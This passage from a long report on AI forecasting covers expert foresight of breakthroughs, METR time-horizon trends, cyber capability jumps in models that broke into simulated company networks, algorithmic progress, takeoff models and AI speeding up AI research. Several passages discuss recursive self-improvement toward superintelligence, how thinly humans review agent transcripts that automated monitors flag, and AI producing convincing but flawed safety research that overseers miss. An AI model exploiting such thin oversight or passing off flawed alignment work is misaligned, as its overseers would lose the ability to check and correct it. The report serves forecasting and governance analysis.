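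A large AI company might also find the breakthrough or adopt it quickly. It would already have investors, lobbyists, and customers who might buy the new system. Regulators could then face both halves of the dilemma at once, knowing little about the new technology and meeting strong commercial resistance to controlling it. They would be better placed if they already had the power to inspect that company, whatever kind of AI it was building.

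### How well experts see breakthroughs coming

The history of fission suggests that if a government waits for experts to agree that a breakthrough is near, it may wait too long. In April 1939 Bohr argued that separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb would take the efforts of an entire country. He was nearly right about the scale of the effort, but the United States went ahead anyway. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, still thought a bomb impossible when war broke out that September.

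Badash and colleagues explain that before 1939 most hopes for atomic energy depended on making known reactions more efficient, and experts had good reasons to doubt that this would work. Nobody had anticipated that an atom could split into two large pieces, so experts could be right about every known method and still be surprised by a new one.

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts found similar disagreement before many other advances. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) reports that few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Doubts and misunderstandings about penicillin delayed its development by ten years. The Manhattan Project's scientists disagreed widely about how powerful their first bomb would be, and some expected it to fail completely. Korzekwa adds that most of these researchers still agreed on the outline of the problem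 and were aware of the gaps in their knowledge.

Korzekwa also finds that the first version of a technology is usually poor. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a short message and failed after three weeks. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient. If a new AI paradigm followed this pattern, researchers would have at least some time to study a weak version.

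People might not have long to prepare once the first version of a technology appears, because progress often speeds up afterward. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every 10 years from 1800 to 1945. After the first laser in 1960, the intensity doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. Doctors used a laser for eye surgery within 18 months of its invention.

Nuclear weapons are Korzekwa's clearest exception to the rule that first versions are poor. The Manhattan Project had very little bomb material and needed a usable weapon quickly, so its engineers solved many practical problems before their first test. Korzekwa suggests that a multi-billion-dollar government project could similarly produce an AI method whose first version was already a major global risk.

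These patterns are based on impressions rather than a systematic count. Many of the examples were first considered for AI Impacts' study of jumps in technological progress, so the sample favours technologies with a clear first version. Korzekwa estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong. If AI follows them, researchers will still be arguing over which methods can produce dangerous abilities when one of those methods first does.

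## Has AI progressed smoothly so far?

In 2012, researchers were impressed when a neural network could name the objects in photographs. By late 2026, AI models could finish software jobs that take a skilled person more than a day. Average scores across many tasks rose fairly steadily in between, and have recently risen faster. But some individual abilities appeared within a single generation of models.

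### Four changes of method

Deep learning took over image recognition after AlexNet's success in 2012, a result that came only a few years earlier than a short trend would have predicted. Later gains were gradual. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an earlier finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold over the next seven years.

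The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the type of neural network behind today's LLMs. The leading type before it, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2017 levels of compute, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute as a transformer to do equally well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a 77-fold gain is worth about four years of progress, which is a real jump but well short of the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

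Training from human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the reward, came next. It turned text predictors into usable assistants, and ChatGPT made AI a subject of daily conversation within weeks of its release in November 2022. ChatGPT was sudden mainly for the public and for governments, as measured ability did not jump to match. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the length of software tasks the best models could complete grew smoothly from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months.

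Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, seem to have sped up progress without causing a large jump. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the length of METR's tasks that AI can complete had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for much faster progress, with models handling eight-hour tasks by August 2025. That didn't happen, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability. Those three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

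### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate this, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, including 66 new short ones, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which its chance of success is 50%.

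The best model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so their ratio is only rough.

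METR had to change its tasks because models were becoming too capable for them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, describes even the newly expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved too many of the tasks for the test to distinguish between them. Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate. As of January 2026, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

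These problems affect the horizons more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

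Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the units. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's chart.

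Workplace data from OpenAI and Google show AI performing well below forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data the two companies published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times the horizon observed at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon observed at Google. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the observed horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Faisal also reports that METR asked models to design AI tests for its own research, and that none of the designs was good enough to use. The best came close to the required standard, which every model had clearly missed a year before.

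This gap is reassuring about how soon AI will replace whole research teams, but less so about hacking. An attacker can usually see at once whether an attack worked, so hacking is more like METR's checkable tasks than like most office work.

A second overall measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. METR used a version of it to study Anthropic's models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that the models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and METR thinks AI's contribution to AI research probably explains most of the speed-up.

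Outsiders have trouble checking whether progress has been smooth. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public data points fit a smooth acceleration, but the forum user dprkay (2026) replotted them in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a smaller acceleration, to about 1.6 times the earlier pace.

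### Less time for each step

A steady doubling time looks calm on a chart with a logarithmic scale, where it makes a straight line. But each doubling covers as much ground as all the earlier ones together. The time a model needs to get from one horizon to another is:

**months needed = doubling time × log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon)**

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it takes about eleven months to grow from one hour to nine, an increase of one eight-hour working day. The same increase takes about six weeks starting from 27 hours, and 12 days starting from 100 hours. The growth is smooth throughout, but it leaves less and less time to study models at each stage before the next arrives.

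A shorter doubling time makes this worse. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Starting from 27 hours, models would reach 167 in about 18 months at the old seven-month doubling time, and in about nine and a half months at the new one. An agency that planned an 18-month rule-making process around the old trend would finish roughly nine months after models reached that level.

### Sudden abilities within a smooth total

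An average of test scores can rise smoothly even when individual scores jump. If an index gives equal weight to fifteen tests and a model goes from 0% to 100% on one of them, the index rises by less than seven points. When scores on different tests jump at different times, the index may seem to climb steadily.

Success on long tasks also tends to jump because every step has to work. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, with no retries. It completes the attack about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Real models can often retry a failed step, so this example is simplified, but it shows how steady gains in reliability can look like a sudden new ability.

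Cybersecurity provides the clearest examples. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

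The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so people were looking much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it. So even within cybersecurity, one skill had clearly jumped, while finding flaws, a closely related skill, may have continued on trend.

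Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview was on trend for a model of its size, and that the real break was that Anthropic could again build a much larger one. Defenders must repair their software about as quickly either way, but the distinction matters more to forecasters, who might be able to see a larger training run coming.

A second case was more abrupt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. AISI then built harder networks. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published that December, both of OpenAI's new models broke into the hardest network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)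 reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a security testing company, compares two of the same models on other tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
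|---|---|---|
| AISI's hardest network | 0% | 100% |
| Irregular's attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular's real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular's real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular's real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |

The same improvement in the model can appear as a jump from failure to success, roughly a doubling, or no change, depending on how hard the test is for the model. Someone who had seen only AISI's hardest test would have seen no progress until the model could complete it. Partial scores on easier tests gave better warning, although they did not show when the model would be able to compromise the hardest network.

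### Many small gains, or a few large ones

Whether progress stays smooth depends partly on where it comes from. Genewein and colleagues give the usual account: a roughly threefold gain each year, mostly from small changes. Ho and colleagues' estimate, drawn from more than 200 evaluations of language models, fits that rate and implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find those gains by changing one part of a small model at a time. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding other researchers' results, the team could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

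They think most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. To measure it, they define a new algorithm's *compute-equivalent gain*, f(C), so that the new algorithm needs only C ÷ f(C) compute to match the old one's result with compute C. For many small improvements, f stays about the same at every scale, but for the transformer it grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

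The other large gain came in 2022 from correcting how developers divided compute between a bigger network and more training text. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, efficiency rose 3,360-fold from 2017 to 2023. The transformer accounted for a 352-fold gain and the correction for a 3.7-fold gain, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, explains why this could look like steady invention. Suppose the transformer beats the LSTM by some factor at 2018 scale and by ten times that factor at 2025 scale. If developers switched in 2018 and then only bought more chips, the usual method would show a further tenfold gain from algorithms, even though nobody had improved an algorithm after the switch. Byrnes, who has no experience of training LLMs, guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart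 from the transformer and well-chosen settings for it, add up to a gain of less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the drop could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better training data. The split is a guess, but it shows how a large drop in cost can come mostly from sources other than new algorithms.

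Neither analysis is conclusive. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million adjustable weights, a tiny fraction of a leading LLM's, so their main figures are extrapolations. Byrnes leaves training on human feedback and reasoning out of the efficiency figure, treating it as a change in what models do. One could reasonably count it, because a small model with this training can match a much larger one without it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes such training and estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold each year from 2023 to 2025. Part of that fall may come from training small models on the output of larger ones, which helps followers catch up more than it advances the leaders.

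If progress consists of many small gains, forecasting is fairly easy because no single idea matters much, luck averages out, and next year's improvement should resemble last year's. A large jump would be surprising, because it would need many discoveries at once or one unlike any recent discovery.

If the most important ideas are few and help only at large scale, AI's smooth record reflects smooth growth in compute. Forecasters could then predict much of the next year's progress from chip orders and data centres, which are easier to observe than research ideas. But if spending stalled, the apparent progress in algorithms would slow too. Forecasters could not predict the next large idea from the trend, and it might look unremarkable in a small experiment. Researchers would have to test it at several scales and see whether its advantage grew to recognise its importance.

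*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, adds that larger experiments make such ideas easier to find. With today's compute, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so researchers would be unlikely to overlook transformers for long. It also points out that each new level of compute may open up a different set of useful ideas. Past gains would then be a poor guide to how many remain, and the next set could be far larger than the last or almost empty.

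### What a forecaster could have told a regulator

At the end of 2025, the leading model on METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. A forecaster who assumed a seven-month doubling time would have predicted about 16 hours a year later, or about 33 hours with the faster 2025 rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes making a similar forecast in January, with a middle estimate of 24 hours and a likely range of 15 to 40.

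By March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra expected more than 100 by the end of the year. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours does not show which forecast was better, because both forecasts were about the older kind of task. Either forecast would have been useful to a regulator, because both implied that within a year AI would probably be doing software work that takes people days. The regulator could also have learned that AI was likely to improve faster at coding and hacking than at work that calls for judgement, because developers could train models on tasks with checkable answers.

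The forecaster could not have named the month in which a particular dangerous ability would arrive. AISI had closely followed earlier models and built its hardest test network with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, yet it had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). No one could have reliably predicted when another change as important as the transformer would come either, because one or two such changes in a decade are too few to give a reliable rate.

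A regulator could use the overall trend to decide how many inspectors to hire and how much to spend on testing. Protecting against a specific ability requires a wider margin for error. Mythos Preview may have been as much as 13 months ahead of its trend, so a hospital that aimed to secure its software by the date projected from the trend could have been more than a year late.

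## How short could the last stretch of a continuous path be?

A trend in AI ability depends on how fast people do the research behind it. If AI takes over part of that research, the work can speed up, and the last steps to AGI and superintelligence then take less time than the old trend implied, even without a breakthrough or a sudden jump.

### How fast a "slow" takeoff can be

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year, close to the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. On Bostrom's older scale, which AI Impacts sets out beside Christiano's definition, a takeoff is fast if it takes minutes to days and moderate if it takes months or years. Much of what Christiano calls slow is therefore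 moderate on Bostrom's scale.

A four-year doubling of economic output may give less than four years' warning. Suppose output grows by 3%, 3%, 20% and 60% in successive years, then doubles in the fifth. This counts as a slow takeoff because output doubled over the first four years, but growth looks ordinary in the first two. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a reason to expect something similar. AI can improve gradually while the part of the economy it drives is still too small to affect the total, and by the time growth clearly rises, AI may be close to transforming everything. Governments that want early warning would do better to watch AI research than economic growth.

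### The research loop and its brakes

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the speed of a takeoff with a simple relation:

**rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving**

When AI supplies some of the effort, each better model adds to the effort that goes into the next one. Progress speeds up if effort grows faster than difficulty, and slows down if it grows more slowly. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the effort, but makes the next doubling 1.5 times as hard. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third just under 7. If each doubling instead makes the next 2.5 times as hard, the second takes 15 months and the third nearly 19, even though the effort still doubles each time.

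Recursive self-improvement means AI doing a growing part of the work of building better AI. In that work, a researcher chooses a question, writes code for an experiment, runs it on the company's chips, studies the result and decides what to try next. Ideas that work go into the next model, which can then do more of these steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic thinks such a system is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

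The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how fast the whole loop can run. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project takes half as long, and further improvements in coding can't shorten it further. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, warns that this does not mean eight times as much research. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output in all of Kwa's models, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

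Compute for experiments is another limit. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, but if experiments are already waiting for chips, the extra copies mostly make the queue longer. Choosing the right experiments then matters more than coding quickly. Diminishing returns also slow the loop, because researchers tend to find the easier improvements first. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Outsiders can't check this properly because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

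Of the things that slow AI development, human review is the easiest for a company to cut. At Anthropic, people already see very little of what AI agents do. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work each week, and about 50 of the most urgent go to a human, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

An invented example shows what a rising research speed does to the end of a path. Suppose AI would become dangerous after three more years of progress at the pace research had before AI helped with it:

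| Research speed, compared with the old pace | Months to cover the three years of progress | Months for the final year of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Same throughout | 36 | 12 |
| Double throughout | 18 | 6 |
| Double for six months, then triple | 14 | 4 |
| Double for six months, then quadruple | 12 | 3 |

In the last row, the first six months cover what would have taken a year at the old pace of research, and the next six cover what would have taken two. Limiting research to three times the old pace would add only two months.

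### Two models of takeoff

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, Tom Davidson studied how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020. His main inputs were the effective compute needed to train each kind of AI, the growth in spending, and the rate of improvement in chip performance and algorithms. As AI automates more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster.

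Suppose full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, closing that gap takes four years. If AI's help raises growth to a hundredfold a year at the halfway point, it takes three. Davidson's central estimate for the whole stretch was also about three years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that early AI systems shorten the first stages only slightly, while later ones do most of the research and shorten the last stages much more. The acceleration would therefore surprise people mostly near the end, when they have the least time to change their plans.

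AI Futures (2025), the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, built a more detailed model with three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste (judgement about what is worth trying), and finally improves itself rapidly. The model uses inputs including trends in compute and in AI's time horizon to estimate dates for milestones such as full automation of coding and superintelligence. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

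METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight adjustable parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, a range too wide to be much help in forecasting any particular year. But extremely powerful AI still arrives in the simpler model without full coding automation or superhuman research taste, both of which are required for the fast scenarios in the AI Futures Model.

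### What happened in 2026

METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, which suggests that AI sped up research earlier than many forecasters expected. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times for the speed-up. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

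The result is less certain than its interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. The measure also covers well-specified tasks, where AI does best. Globaia adds that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

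Anthropic has also estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To get this figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家 reports that more than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, but none was fully autonomous. Anthropic expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged.

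A model from the same family did the grading, so its errors may favour Claude. The share also doesn't measure speed. If the tasks Claude led had once taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, research would go only about 35% faster. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on only a few months of data, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

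Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company crosses when AI ability improves twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said it might soon meet this threshold, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR's more restrained *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

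By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the company's latest models and in how quickly it released them. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) describes this as AI helping with tasks such as designing architectures, generating training data and debugging.

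Both statements can be true. In Bostrom's relation, AI can supply much more of the effort without raising the rate of improvement if improvement has also become harder. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after three further Gemini 4 releases, and the interview included no measured speed-up. DeepMind's finding is a good reason not to assume that the whole industry is moving at Anthropic's estimated pace, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because the fastest company largely determines when dangerous AI first appears.

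### Can AI do safety research as fast?

Faster capability research would be less worrying if AI sped up safety research equally. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten problems in small open models. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests).

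Five AI agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried again after seeing its score. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one test hidden from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten problems.

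For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents found a better method on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the humans earned $150 an hour. The setup favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

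AI may also be able to help align a stronger successor. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

All of this work relied on a score that the agents could try to raise. They would have no such score for a failure that was new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Other failures may appear only when a model works for days, which makes every trial slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

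Models are much worse at deciding which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to pick the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models. But the results suggest that the models' gains in coding and hacking have not carried over to this kind of judgement.

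Models also have trouble with the judgement that capability research requires. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work that human researchers in the same areas went on to do. AI agents fell well short, mainly in turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. They may be improving at smaller decisions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

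Capability researchers can partly make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and keeping those that raise a score, but safety researchers can do this only for problems they know how to measure. For other safety problems, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither humans nor other AI systems notice. A company might then be confident that it had aligned its next model when it had not. Speeding up the research would make this worse, because people would have more to check and less time to check it.

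### How much notice would be left

In the earlier worked example, the continuous path had three years of notice and 3.6 years of usable lead time. Suppose the three years of notice were estimated at the old pace of research, and AI then doubled that pace for six months and quadrupled it for the next six. Notice would fall to one year and usable lead time to 1.6 years, half the breakthrough path's 3.2. The breakthrough path might also be shorter if AI helped find the new paradigm sooner.

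AI could make the remaining year more productive. Suppose AI does half of a safety project ten times as fast, but the other half, judgement and checking, still takes people as long as before. A 12-month project then takes 6.6 months, so a year of notice yields about 22 months of safety work at the old rate. But in the same year, AI's abilities would advance as much as they would have in 36 months at the old rate.

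Governments would gain much less from AI labour. It could help officials draft a rule, but it would not shorten a public consultation or a parliamentary timetable by much. With a year's notice, an agency that needed 18 months to make a rule would have to start six months before the notice came.

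## Does AGI need a breakthrough, and how soon could one come?

Most forecasts of a fast final stretch assume that LLMs can become good enough to take over AI research, but many AI researchers doubt that LLMs will ever lead to AGI. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

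Someone who thought LLMs needed only a better memory could have given the same answer as someone who wanted to start again without them, so the 76% may not all think AGI requires a breakthrough. Most respondents worked at universities, not at the companies doing the scaling, and they answered before AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### What LLMs may be missing

LeCun thinks LLMs learn from the wrong material. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world. He thinks LLMs do well at programming and mathematics because those fields involve predictable sequences, while most information from the real world is much harder to predict. He wants to build "world models", which predict the results of an action so that a system can compare plans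 before acting. Brown University (2026) reported that this would mean training on images, video, audio and scientific data as well as text.

LeCun also points out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him calling LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video from industrial sensors. The driving example supports the narrower claim that people need far less data than AI to learn something new.

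Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the most support to that narrower claim. In a 2025 interview he said that today's models generalise much worse than people do, and that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. He guessed that an AI able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that LLMs learn to imitate what a person would say next rather than predict what will happen next, so they never learn from comparing their predictions with what actually happens. He wants agents that learn from the results of their own actions for as long as they run.

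Byrnes makes a similar argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. Imitating human text gives LLMs a lot of ability quickly, but he thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language did. Byrnes doubts that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would ever write grammatically.

Byrnes's main evidence for a better learning method is the human brain. Its design is simple enough to fit in the genome, and people have used their brains to invent farming, science and rockets. This shows that such a method exists, but not that LLMs can't reach the same abilities in another way. Byrnes believes they never will, but he doesn't argue for that in the essay.

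Several of these critics have started companies. LeCun left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University. Fortune (2025) reports that the company aims to build systems that observe the physical world and interact with it as people do. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns from its own experience. Some less famous researchers have also lost faith in LLMs. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying them.

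People who expect a breakthrough disagree about whether to fear it. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he isn't worried at all about AI wiping out humanity, and he blames recent incidents with AI agents on badly designed test environments. Byrnes expects the new paradigm to be far more dangerous than LLMs.

### Why others expect LLMs to be enough

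Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them would agree, if asked, that AI methods might change in important ways before superintelligence arrives, but that they answer every other question about the future as if no such change were coming.

The best argument that AGI doesn't need a breakthrough is that LLMs keep improving. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that LLMs still get better with more compute, so the best way to forecast AI is to extrapolate that progress. The AI Futures and METR takeoff models do roughly this, and neither requires a new paradigm.

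People who extrapolate also expect developers to fill the gaps with additions. For continual learning, a company could collect what its AI agents learned in a month of work and use it to train the next model. Knowledge would then build up from one model to the next, even though each model's weights stayed frozen. But the new model would also learn the old one's mistakes, and might then make more of them. The company could prevent this by checking the lessons first, but only in fields where checking is reliable. The most reliable checks are in mathematics, which is also where LLMs made their most surprising progress in 2026.

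### What the mathematical proofs show

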